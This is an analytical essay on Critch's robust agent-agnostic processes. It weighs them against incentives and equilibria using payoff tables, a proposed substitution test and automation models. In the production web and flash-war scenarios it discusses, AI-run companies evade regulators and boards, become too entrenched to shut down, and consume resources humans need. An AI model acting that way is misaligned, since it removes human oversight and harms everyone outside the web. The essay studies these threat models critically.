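# Do robust agent-agnostic processes explain more about AI catastrophe than incentives and equilibria do?

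## What is a robust agent-agnostic process, and what is it being compared with?

A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process in a group of agents that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps, and that recovers when something disturbs one of those agents. The agents can be people, companies, governments or AI systems. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in March 2021, with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, to describe how AI could end human control of the world, and then human life, without any single person or machine causing it.

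Much writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns a single powerful system that pursues goals its makers never intended. Researchers call scenarios with one AI-enabled superpower "unipolar" and scenarios with several "multipolar". In November 2020, Critch published a long post arguing for research on interactions among many AI systems and many people, but it contained no concrete story in which such interactions kill everyone. He published such stories four months later in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

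Economists can already explain how groups arrive at outcomes that none of their members wanted. They ask what each participant would gain from each choice (its incentives), and they look for equilibria, states in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. The dispute is over whether Critch's idea explains anything about an AI catastrophe that incentives and equilibria do not.

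### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's example of a RAAP is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the group has leaders and followers throughout, though not always the same ones. People drift between the front, where they tend to choose the route, and the back, where they tend to follow.

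Critch says that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to separate that friend from the group. He suspects that some routes to AI catastrophe are similar, in that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems or companies would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure around them.

The analogy is incomplete, though, because the walkers chose their destination and want to reach it, whereas nobody in Critch's catastrophe stories wants the outcome the process leads to. The example shows how a group can keep to a course while its members swap places, but not why it would keep to a course that its members hate. Critch uses competition to explain that.

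He does not treat the process as an agent with its own aims, and he does not think all RAAPs are bad. In his view, high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents, depend on routines that work no matter who is on shift. Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, used "agent-agnostic" in a more economic sense, for settings where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. An analyst of such a setting would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in and whether unions exist before asking what any one firm may do.

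### The production web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies build "management assistants" on it, and managers discover that the software can manage their staff without them. Companies that hold back fall behind, so nearly every industry automates. The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade among themselves. They include companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. They form a "production web" that needs no input from outside. One member develops an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

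Each company's objective is loosely to maximise production in its sector, although the true objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters. Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts find no harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to daily life for anyone to stop them. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

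That is version 1a. In version 1b, engineering is automated first. Coding assistants displace engineers and even chief technology officers, some companies use the assistants to build negotiation software, and one company later develops a "manager assistant". Version 1c starts like 1a, but the banks keep up by automating themselves. Regulators also do better for a while, because they can demand detailed reports from the companies and their banks. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract production web companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. Some people ask their governments for a shutdown, but the governments can't find a way to carry one out without civil war.

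The order of automation, the fate of the banks and the quality of the records vary between versions, but in all of them automation grows, human control shrinks and human life ends, with competitive pressure to produce in the background. Critch regards this pressure as a control loop, meaning feedback that detects when a system leaves its course and pushes it back. In a fast version, 1d, self-governing trading programs take over much of the economy within months and are covering the Earth with factories early in the second year.

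The matching endings clarify Critch's claim but give little reason to believe it, because he wrote all the versions and chose how each would end. He also varied only some of the conditions. Governments fall behind in every version, and no version has the leading countries agree on limits and keep to them.

Critch later retold the story with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. Another change is that the companies now pursue a vague mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. *TASRA* also reduces the plot to four steps. First, AI spreads while it is helping its users. Second, competition leads institutions to automate, and to prefer automated trading partners because deals with them close faster. Third, people fail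 to agree on when and how far to slow this down. Fourth, once the loop of production and consumption has closed, the companies inside it have no commercial reason to protect human beings.

### Two attributions

Critch offers two ways to explain the cause if one of these stories came true. The agent-focused attribution is that many agents together destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant role but none being primarily responsible. The agent-agnostic attribution is that competitive pressure to increase production set off processes that gradually excluded humans from control and finally from existence.

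Critch treats the agent-focused and process-focused views as compatible, like chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body without contradicting each other. He finds it useful to have both because they suggest different interventions. Someone focused on the agents will want to give each of them suitably strong preferences against the marginalisation and extinction of humans, while someone focused on the process will want to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of interacting. He calls both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary", but admits that nobody has yet worked out what a tolerable level of competitive pressure would be.

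Critch contrasts blaming a set of agents with blaming a process. An economist would not offer quite either explanation, but the process Critch blames, competitive pressure, is a very familiar economic cause. A defender of RAAPs therefore faces two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The idea clearly differs from looking for the faulty AI system, but how it differs from the economics of incentives and equilibria is much harder to see.

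Critch places the idea close to equilibrium thinking. He reads Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* as an attempt to show how a society can get stuck with bad RAAPs. He wants to add one point in particular to earlier writing about "market forces", which is that the steps of the process are somewhat insensitive to who carries them out.

### Equilibria, externalities and rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines its subject as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes that none of them may have intended. Game theorists have therefore routinely studied disasters without a culprit from the start, and their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma.

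Kuhn (2025), in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, tells it with two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, whom the police hold in separate cells. Each cares far more about personal freedom than about the other's welfare. A prosecutor offers each of them the same deal: confess while your accomplice stays silent, and you go free while your accomplice serves a long sentence. With one common choice of prison terms, the possibilities are these:

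| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | 1 year each | Tanya 3 years, Cinque 0 |
| **Tanya confesses** | Tanya 0, Cinque 3 years | 2 years each |

If Cinque stays silent, Tanya does better by confessing (0 years instead of 1). If he confesses, she still does better by confessing (2 years instead of 3). Cinque faces the same choice, so both confess and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent. Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes as an outcome in which nobody would have benefited by unilaterally choosing a different move. It is also a bargaining failure, because both robbers would have preferred an agreement they could have made if they had been able to talk and commit to it.

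The same table shows what each of Critch's interventions would look like in miniature. Suppose that Tanya and Cinque came to mind each other's years in prison as much as their own. Each would then look at the total, which is two years if both stay silent, three if one confesses and four if both do, and each would stay silent whatever the other did. That changes the agents. Alternatively, leave them as selfish as before and suppose that their gang punishes every confession with something as bad as two extra years in prison. Confessing now costs Tanya the equivalent of two years if Cinque is silent and four if he is not, against one and three for silence. She stays silent, and so does he. (Any penalty worth more than one year would do.)

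Economists call that kind of repair mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. Critch also describes the whole task of avoiding unsafe RAAPs, or securing safe ones, as a mechanism design problem.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who took no part in the decision. For example, a factory that saves money by polluting a river harms the people downstream. In the production web, the companies use up water and air that everyone outside the web needs, so the ending is an externality of the largest possible size. Critch and Russell use the word when they argue that audits of individual companies will not be enough and that some institution must monitor how automated systems interact worldwide. Economists have worked on the underlying problem for a century, and Andrei and Garlappi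 call designing effective regulation for activities with externalities a central challenge in economics.

### Where AI alignment comes in

Single-agent alignment means making one AI system try to do what its own user or owner wants. Critch and Russell call one person delegating to one system "single/single delegation" and distinguish it from cases in which many people delegate to many systems. They warn that in those cases the separate systems or human-AI teams can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one's efforts undo the others'.

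The robbers' case shows why the distinction might matter. Suppose each has a perfectly loyal AI lawyer that must decide separately whether to confess. Tanya's lawyer wants the shortest sentence for her, so it looks at the same table and confesses for her. Cinque's lawyer does the same. Both systems are aligned with their clients, but each client still serves two years. Loyal lawyers that could talk and sign a binding deal would get their clients shorter sentences, and much of the 2021 debate was about how readily advanced AI systems would make such deals.

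*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm from advanced AI, draws a version of this distinction. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The paper leaves these risks out of scope because they often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. This supports Critch on an important point, since it implies that a developer could carry out its whole technical plan and still not address a class of disasters. But the paper lists the main drivers of structural risk as "incentives,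 culture, etc.", so an economist could fairly ask what the term "robust agent-agnostic process" adds.

Two papers make the point about groups more strongly. *Institutional AI* (2026) holds that a system made entirely of compliant components may behave unsafely as a whole, depending on the components' incentives, connections and influence on one another. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) says that alignment "does not compose". The example of Tanya and Cinque's lawyers shows that this can happen, but not that it would happen on the scale of the production web, where the people the companies are supposed to serve include those who die.

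### Three senses of "explains more"

"Explains more" can mean at least three things here, and RAAPs do better on some of them than on others.

One account may explain more than another by deriving outcomes that the other cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, anyone can deduce from the prison terms and the robbers' selfishness that both will confess. Critch's post contains no deduction of that kind. To show that robust agent-agnostic processes explain more in this sense, a defender would need an outcome that follows from the structure of a process and that no model of incentives yields. Economists, in turn, would have to derive the whole production web, including how the companies end up failing their own shareholders, which puzzled the alignment researcher Paul Christiano when he read the story in 2021.

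An account may also cover more changes of circumstance. Critch considers what would happen if management jobs disappeared before engineering jobs, or if banks automated themselves instead of dropping out, and says the end would be the same each time. The payoff table gives precise results for a different sort of change. Both robbers still confess if the penalty is worth half a year, but stay silent if it is worth two years. The table leaves out any process by which they reach those choices. *Paradoxes and Problems in the Causal Interpretation of Equilibrium Economics* (Dogra, 2024) argues that equilibrium assumptions in general relate different people's beliefs and behaviour without describing a process that causes the relation to hold. In the restaurant example, the group would be in equilibrium if nobody wanted to leave it. That doesn't explain how a straggler gets back to the group, which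 is what calling the process "robust" is supposed to explain. So there may be room here for a theory of RAAPs, provided that someone can say which disturbances a given process survives.

In the remaining, practical sense, an account explains more if it can point to remedies that its rival would miss. In the "flash wars", the second family of stories in Critch's post, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's arsenals and deter attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in another human officers watch the screens and have public orders to retaliate. In both versions, one system malfunctions and everyone dies. Someone looking for the faulty part would make the detectors more reliable, and Critch agrees that this would help. He adds that deterring threats with threats is just as essential to the outcome, and that a remedy could start there, for instance with ways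 to de-escalate.

That seems right as a correction to a search for faulty machines, but it is less convincing as a correction to economics. Strategists have used game theory to study deterrence since the 1950s, and Critch's own general remedy, mechanism design, is a branch of economics. Gilbert's practical suggestion also drew on economics. He thought multipolar failure was most likely to come about through particular forms of market failure, which might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

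Sceptics make two objections to the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process. They say it is too vague to test, because nobody has specified which agents should be able to change, and by how much, without changing the outcome. They also say it restates what economists already say about competition, externalities and failed bargains. Defenders reply that the concept identifies a class of failures that fixing one AI system at a time cannot prevent.

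## Is the concept precise enough to be tested?

Testing a claim requires knowing in advance which observations would count against it. Critch's examples make this difficult because they are so varied. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives examples ranging from friends walking to a restaurant to wars and economies, which he considers relatively obvious cases. They also include AI companies that lower their safety standards because any company that keeps them falls behind. The building of tightly coupled systems, in which trouble in one part spreads quickly to the rest, counts too, because engineers often patch such systems by coupling their parts even more tightly. Critch even includes a process that would protect society, Clark and Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition between ways of regulating AI.

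A concept can cover animals as different as bats and whales and still be precise, as "mammal" is, because zoologists agree on what would disqualify an animal. Critch does not say what would disqualify a process from being a RAAP. He writes that the steps are "somewhat agnostic" as to who carries them out, and elsewhere that the process is not "particularly sensitive" to it. Almost every group activity meets that standard for some changes in who takes part and fails it for others. For example, an orchestra can get through a violin concerto without one of its back-row second violinists, but not without the soloist.

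This gives the sceptic a strong case. The concept predicts nothing if believers in RAAPs can use it to explain opposite outcomes after the event. If a company refuses to automate and its rivals take its customers, a believer will say that the process was robust. If the refusal instead spreads and the whole industry stops automating, the believer can say that this was never a RAAP, or that another RAAP, in some other industry or country, is still leading to the same outcome.

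Critch comes closest to a definition in a passage for readers who want to treat the processes themselves as agents. Such an agent, R, is a RAAP running on "host agents" A₁ to Aₙ if R's boundary (the line between it and its surroundings) cuts across theirs and R tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with one of them. He then advises against reading the post this way because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. The definition wouldn't settle much anyway. It covers interference with one host but not with two. It also requires only that R keep functioning and doesn't specify where R leads, so a chess club that keeps running after losing its treasurer would probably qualify.

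One commenter, who found the post very insightful, asked for a more detailed description of the RAAPs in its stories. The candidates were competitive pressure to produce, a drift towards easily measured goals such as profit, and strong incentives to build powerful systems without equally strong incentives to reflect on their use. The commenter pictured a web of such processes, with several points where people could intervene, and asked whether that was right or whether there was a single true RAAP. Stopping a single process would be enough, but in a web another process could do the same damage, and evidence against one would not rule out the others. The commenter also wanted a study of just one RAAP, covering its cause, the evidence that it exists and its influence on different stories of catastrophe.

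Critch argues that people should not have to wait for convincing solutions before acknowledging a problem, since bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. That is a good reply to someone who demands a remedy, but it does not answer the objection that the concept is vague. A doctor can diagnose a disease that has no cure, but she must also be able to tell who doesn't have it. Similarly, a sceptic who finds the concept vague wants a description of what the world would look like if the problem did not exist.

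In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object more broadly that people who warn that AI will destroy the world have no standard argument and no single text to respond to. They have an interest in the matter, because they wrote the essay for the website of their company, Mechanize, whose work these critics say will destroy the world. RAAPs do have a founding text, so that objection doesn't apply to them. The title's charge of unfalsifiability is more serious, because nobody can rerun human extinction with a different set of companies. But the production web has many steps before extinction, and some are ordinary business decisions that researchers could study.

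### Roles and paths

Gilbert's criterion, that roles explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do, is sharper and suggests a test. One could predict how far each of fifty markets will have automated in ten years, first from structure alone, such as the number of competitors, the cost of entry and the strictness of the regulator. A second set of predictions would also use the identity of the firms and the character of their managers. If the extra facts hardly improve the predictions, Gilbert's description fits. Critch similarly borrows from sociology the idea of a "field", a social arena in which the surrounding structure explains what people want and do. He summarises the connection as "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs".

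Gilbert's version differs somewhat from Critch's, though. Gilbert is concerned with decisions that lead to path-dependent behaviour, in which early events decide the outcome. Critch says nearly the opposite about the production web, that the order of automation does not change the outcome.

The two can be reconciled if the path matters only until an economy enters the production web. Small differences might decide the outcome before that point, while even large disturbances might not change it afterwards. Neither Critch nor Gilbert says where that point is, so a tester would have to specify where the process starts as well as where it ends.

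They may not have the same range of cases in mind. Another commenter proposed the central metaphor of *The Narrow Corridor*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book about liberty and the balance between state and society, as a candidate RAAP. Gilbert replied that the concept was meant less to safeguard individual liberty than to describe a principled relationship between markets and states. That description doesn't seem to cover the case of friends on their way to a restaurant, which involves neither a market nor a state.

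### What the control loop has to contain

Critch thinks some control loop probably keeps a robust process going. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Similarly, a straggler on the walk sees that the group has drawn ahead and walks faster until the gap closes. In both cases one can identify what detects the deviation and what corrects it.

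The loop in the production web is competitive pressure, which Critch says eliminates slower and weaker production processes, including human beings. The phrase "competitive pressure" doesn't identify a detector or a corrector, but an economist could supply both. Customers compare prices and delivery times, investors compare returns, and they abandon the company that does worse. That company then copies its rivals or shrinks. This is a real loop, but people also use "competitive pressure" to mean only that slow companies disappear, and in that sense it can't explain why they disappear.

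To distinguish the loop from its effect, someone has to measure the loop's strength separately. Suppose a company keeps its human negotiators and charges slightly more than its rivals as a result. If it loses a fifth of its remaining customers every year, it has a third of them left after five years and about a tenth after ten. If it loses one in a hundred every year, it still has nine-tenths of them after ten years, and its managers may never notice the pressure. The company is under "competitive pressure" in both cases, but only in the first is the pressure strong enough that it could empty an industry of human workers within a few years, as happens in Critch's story.

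A later reviewer of Critch's post called it one of the most important ever written on AI doom but was unconvinced by this part. The reviewer objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, when big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against an innovation. The reviewer expected more work on the scenarios to address most of these factors. Perhaps it would, but much of that work would be finding out how strong the loop is, and the fixed ending is an assumption until that is known.

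The direction of competitive pressure is also uncertain. Critch cites policy research emphasising that races to the top and to the middle have happened too, and that competition is likely to work differently in different industries. Whether competition makes a product safer or more dangerous depends on what buyers, insurers and regulators reward, so a defender of RAAPs has to specify those rewards before using competition to predict anything.

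The loop pushes a company to keep up with its rivals, whose speed can change, whereas a thermostat has a fixed setting. If one company slows down, customers notice the difference and leave. If all the companies slow down together, customers have no faster rival to switch to, so this loop does not speed the companies up again unless a newcomer enters the market. This leads to a testable prediction that competitive pressure should defeat a lone objector much more easily than a joint agreement. The prediction fits Critch's remark that talking the whole group out of the restaurant may be easier than detaching one friend.

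In some of Critch's examples, the loop does not steer anyone towards the catastrophe. In his flash wars, an arms race may well preserve the standoff between the two countries, because each answers the other's new weapons, but the war comes from a single fault that nothing corrected. The story is the same whether officers or machines order the retaliation, so the process is agent-agnostic in that respect, but its ending depends on that one fault. Critch would call both the flash wars and the production web RAAPs, although the production web is supposed to absorb disturbances and the standoff turns one into a catastrophe.

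Critch wondered whether "resilient" might be a better word than "robust", and one commenter strongly preferred it. The commenter argued that in everyday language a robust thing is hard to change, while a resilient thing recovers after a change, so a RAAP's outcome is robust because the process behind it is resilient. Professor Sander van der Leeuw draws a similar distinction in an interview that Schneier quotes. He says a robust system withstands pressure without really changing its behaviour, while a resilient one keeps going by making some changes. The distinction matters for testing because the two properties would produce different observations. If an industry is robust in van der Leeuw's sense, one company's refusal to automate will have almost no effect on it, whereas if the industry is resilient, automation will dip and then recover as the other companies respond.

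### The substitution test

The concept can be made precise enough to test, at least for one process at a time. The substitution test (this reference's name, not Critch's) checks whether an outcome persists when someone replaces the agents, changes their order, or reduces their number. Before looking at any results, the tester writes down the roles in the process, the pool of agents that could fill them, the allowed replacements, the outcome, and a threshold for saying that the outcome has persisted.

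One step on the way to the production web is the handover of business negotiations to software. The roles in this step are early adopter, later adopter and regulator. The pool contains every company that could raise enough money to enter the industry. The tester may swap any one company for another from the pool, or change which companies adopt first, but may not change the law or the number of companies. The outcome is that software negotiates nine in ten contracts between these companies within five years, and the threshold is a 90 per cent probability of that outcome.

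In symbols, let a cast *c* be an assignment of agents to roles, and let *C* be the set of casts that the test allows. The process passes at threshold *t* if

P(outcome | *c*) ≥ *t* for every *c* in *C*.

The condition uses "every" because an average over the casts could hide one company whose presence prevents the outcome. A different tester might choose three years, or 80 per cent. The exact numbers matter less than setting them in advance, because the process can then fail the test.

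The outcome must also be narrow enough to be worth predicting. Alex Flint, who has written about systems that steer themselves towards a target, told a reader called Epimetheus that a bomb is not an optimising system, because its target is not small compared with its basin of attraction, the range of starting points that lead to it. A process that ends with "more automation than today" has the same weakness. Almost any history of the next twenty years would end there, whatever the agents did, so we would learn little about the process from seeing that outcome. "Software negotiates nine in ten contracts" is a much smaller target.

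The choice of pool leaves the most room for cheating. If the pool contains only companies that will do anything for profit, the process will pass easily, because the tester has only replaced one profit-seeker with another. If it contains every conceivable agent, hardly any process will pass, because a group made up entirely of saints would refuse to take part in most harmful ones. A fair pool consists of the agents that could get and keep the role, given who provides the money and who makes the appointments. The tester can leave saints out if investors would dismiss a saintly chief executive within a month, but must give some evidence that they would.

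The tester also needs to treat each role separately. Critch says it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the automated companies, as long as they eventually do, and that the task of outpacing them is agnostic about who does it. This makes the production web agnostic about the companies but much less so about the governments. If swapping one competent regulator for another would stop the process, then it isn't agnostic about the regulator's role, no matter how many companies are interchangeable.

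### When one taker is enough

A small calculation shows how a process can be insensitive to individuals without any conspiracy or shared goal. Suppose that a harmful step needs only one taker, such as a company that releases a dangerous program which everyone can then copy. Each of *n* companies refrains with probability 0.9, independently of the others. All of them refrain with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the probability that somebody takes the step is

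P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The table gives this probability for groups of three sizes, and then for two ways of making the companies more careful.

| Number of companies | Each refrains with probability 0.9 | One is certain to refrain, the others as before | Each refrains with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 39% |

With ten companies, making one of them perfectly safe lowers the risk only from 65 to 61 per cent. With fifty, it makes almost no difference. This supports Critch's claim that fixing particular companies may not be enough. But the last column also supports the agent-focused view, since making all ten companies more careful cuts the risk from 65 per cent to about 10. The calculation is evidence against the hope that a few exemplary companies will protect everyone else. In a group of fifty, each company's probability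 of taking the step would have to be only about 0.2 per cent to keep the total risk at 10 per cent.

At a threshold of 90 per cent, the group of ten fails the substitution test even before anyone replaces any of the companies. Any group of at least 22 similar companies reaches the threshold. So whether a process counts as robust can depend on the number of agents, even if they are otherwise the same, and a tester who allows reductions in number may get a different result from one who doesn't.

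The argument also depends on the rule that one company is enough to take the step. If the step instead needed all ten companies, and each would independently join with probability 0.9, it would happen with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A single company that was certain to refuse would reduce this to zero, so the outcome would depend heavily on which companies were involved.

None of these cases has a control loop, because nobody reacts to anybody else. The example of ten companies, one of which is certain to refrain, gains a control loop if the other nine see an opening in the market and each refrains with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9. The probability that somebody takes the step is then 1 − 0.89⁹, which is 65 per cent again. A change of one percentage point in how likely each of the others is to refrain has cancelled the whole benefit of the safe company. The fall from 65 to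 61 per cent was small because there were many possible takers, while the return to 65 is the kind of recovery that Critch's control loop is supposed to produce. A tester who observed only that the risk had barely moved could not tell whether this was due to the number of possible takers or to a control loop.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the example when the agents are AI systems, because many of them may run on the same underlying model. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that in such a "monoculture" one unusual input can make all the agents fail at once, and that an operator may mistake their shared error for well-founded agreement. If the ten companies rely on identical systems that always decide alike, the chance that somebody takes the harmful step falls from 65 to 10 per cent, because there is in effect one decision. But identical systems are much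 worse as safeguards. If ten checkers each miss a fault with probability 0.1, the chance that all of them miss it is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they are copies that always err together.

### Findings that would count against a RAAP

The simplest way to refute agent-agnosticism would be to find a replacement that the test allows and that pushes the outcome below the threshold. Such a replacement is most likely to exist where few agents could fill a role. If the production web needed a component that only one company could make, and a more cautious owner would have kept it off the market, the outcome would depend on who owned that company. Changing the order of automation could have the same effect. For example, Critch would be wrong about this process if automating management first gave engineers time to build controls that survived the later automation.

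Evidence against the control loop would be a company that refused to automate and kept its customers and investors for many years, or one that shrank without any rival taking up the work it had turned down. In either case the loop would be too weak to explain what Critch uses it to explain, even if the whole industry eventually automated for some other reason, such as a government subsidy.

Shared software could also make a process pass the test when it should fail. Suppose the outcome stayed the same when any company replaced another, but disappeared once the companies stopped using the same AI model. A tester who listed only companies in the pool of agents would miss that the outcome depended on another agent, the model.

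In real markets, companies often change their managers because the business is already changing, so a new manager who then automates may be a result of the process rather than a fair substitute for the old one. The most informative replacements happen for unrelated reasons, such as a sudden death, or because an experimenter assigned the agents at random. If the outcome vanished when every agent changed at once, that would not refute the concept. Critch accepts that strong enough preferences in all the agents might prevent the catastrophe, and almost nothing he calls a RAAP would pass a test that allowed that replacement.

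## Can a standard model of competition reproduce the production web?

The best way to test the objection that RAAPs only restate economics is to model the production web using only ordinary incentives and see what the model leaves out. Nobody in the 2021 debate stated this objection outright, so a sceptic has to piece it together from several exchanges under Critch's post, mainly those between Critch and Paul Christiano.

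Christiano agreed that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal. But he said it does the same to people who trade with each other, and he couldn't see why the outcome should be different if well-aligned machines did the trading. He also complained that Critch assumed a serious bargaining failure without explaining it. Critch agreed that it is a bargaining failure if everyone ends up taking part in a system that everyone thinks is bad, and he said his story would have been clearer if it had used that term more often. He also described the companies' pursuit of profit as a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more of it.

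Critch then explained how a board might lose control of its company. At first the automated chief executive holds regular check-ins with the board. The board comes to think these meetings slow the company down and tells the software to act without them, even though the software warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Boards across companies face a collective action problem familiar to economists, in which each wishes the others would stop doing this but none manages to strike a deal.

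### Ten firms and human review

Suppose ten identical firms let software make their decisions, and people review those decisions before they take effect. A firm that removes the review gains 3. The removal also does harm worth 1 to each of the ten firms, including the one that removed the review, perhaps because unreviewed software makes the whole market less stable.

If *m* of the other nine firms have removed their review, a firm that keeps its own ends at −*m*. A firm that removes its review gains 3 but adds one more unit of harm, so it ends at 3 − (*m* + 1) = 2 − *m*. Removal is therefore the dominant choice, because it leaves the firm better off by 2 whatever the others do. All ten firms remove the review and end at 3 − 10 = −7 each, although each would have had 0 if nobody had removed it.

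The table gives the result of several changes to this game.

| Change | Firms that remove review | Each remover ends at | Each keeper ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | −7 | – |
| Swap any firm for another with the same payoffs | 10 | −7 | – |
| Convert one firm, so that it always keeps review | 9 | −6 | −9 |
| Convert four firms | 6 | −3 | −6 |
| Convert all ten firms | 0 | – | 0 |
| Tax removal at 2.5 | 0 | – | 0 |

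An ordinary game therefore reproduces two properties that Critch wanted from a RAAP. First, the outcome does not depend on which firms take part, because the payoffs belong to the role and not to the firm that fills it. Second, converting one firm hardly changes the outcome. It does little for the other firms and leaves the converted firm worse off, at −9.

Converting all ten firms does work, even if each chief executive minds a rival's loss only a quarter as much as the firm's own. Removing review still brings a firm 2, but the harm to its nine rivals now counts as 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the firm keeps its review. Four is the smallest number of firms that gain by holding back together. Each firm in that group ends at −6 instead of −7, but the six firms outside do better still, and a member can improve its own result from −6 to −4 by breaking away.

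A tax on removing the review is simpler. If it is above 2, each firm does better to keep the review, and none of them pays. But suppose a firm can avoid the tax by moving abroad at a cost of 1. Removing the review and moving then gains it 1 over keeping the review, compared with 2 without the tax. All ten firms therefore move and end at −8, which is worse than with no tax. Much the same happens to the stricter countries in version 1c of the production web.

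The trap also needs at least four firms, whether each removal still harms every firm by 1 or its total harm of 10 is split equally among the firms. In the first case, three firms would all remove their review and end at 0, no worse off than before. In the second, each of three firms would lose 3.3 from its own removal and gain only 3, so none would remove its review.

This game has no control loop. When the tenth firm changes its mind, the other nine don't react, because removing the review was already their best choice. Investors who compare returns would create a control loop by moving their money from the firm at −9 to its rivals at −6, or to a new firm that replaces it and removes the review. That would bring the number of firms that remove the review back to ten. The speed would depend on how far the firm that changed its mind falls behind, and we can't work that out from the payoffs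 of a game played once.

The numbers 3 and 1 are invented. Whoever sets up the game makes it a trap by choosing them, much as Critch chose how his stories would end. A more convincing model would derive the harm from something firms actually do to each other.

### Automation that destroys its own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) offer such a model in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In it, a firm that replaces its workers with AI causes harm by leaving them with less to spend, which reduces revenue for every firm that sells to them.

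Each of *N* identical firms chooses the fraction *a* of its tasks to automate. An automated task saves *s*, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. It also destroys spending worth *ℓ*, which depends on the wage, on how much of their income workers spend in that industry, and on how much of the lost income they recover through new jobs or benefits. All the firms sell at the same price and share the industry's revenue equally, so each bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss that one automated task causes. Automation also gets harder as it proceeds, at a rate *k*. The change in firm *i*'s profit, for each task it started with, is

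*s* *a*ᵢ − (*ℓ*/*N*)(*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ) − (*k*/2) *a*ᵢ².

With ten firms, *s* = 3, *ℓ* = 10 and *k* = 0, the model is the same as the game above. Automating everything is a dominant strategy, and every firm ends with a payoff of −7.

When *k* is above zero, and the solution lies between no automation and full automation, each firm, choosing independently, automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The firms' total profit would be highest at a rate of (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap widens as the number of firms grows, because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage. A monopolist bears all of it, so there is no gap. In one illustration, the AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30 per cent of the pay they lose. With very many firms, the industry then automates at twice the rate that would be best for its owners.

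The model can also be used to compare remedies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income leaves the rate of automation unchanged, because it adds the same amount to a firm's revenue whatever the firm does. In the ten-firm game, it would be like giving every firm 5. They would all end at −2 instead of −7, but a firm would still earn 2 more by removing the review than by keeping it. A proportional tax on profits also fails, because it shrinks this advantage without eliminating it. At 50 per cent, the tax would cut the advantage from 2 to 1, so firms would still remove the review. Giving workers shares in their firms and agreements among some of the firms both reduce the excess automation, but only a tax on each automated task eliminates it. In the general model, the right tax equals the damage to all the other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). That would be 9 in the ten-firm game,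 although anything above 2 is enough there because firms either automate completely or not at all.

An extension in which AI also produces more than the worker it replaces comes even closer to Critch's story. A firm that automates faster than its rivals then gains market share, so it has a further reason to automate quickly. Because every firm has this incentive, they all automate more, but their market shares end up unchanged. Better AI therefore makes the problem worse. This is the mechanism behind Critch's remark that companies which hold back fall behind, and here it follows from stated assumptions.

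But it took extreme numbers to turn this model into the ten-firm game. An industry would lose 10 in spending while saving only 3 if, for example, its workers earned 10, spent all of it on the industry's products and never found other work, and the AI that replaced them cost 7. With the milder figures for spending and new jobs in the illustration above, and no integration costs, full automation lowers the firms' profits only if AI costs more than 65 per cent of the wage. At 30 per cent, the owners gain and only the workers lose. Automation therefore leaves the owners worse off when machines are not much cheaper than workers, whereas the production web depends on machines that are far cheaper.

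### Harm to people outside the market

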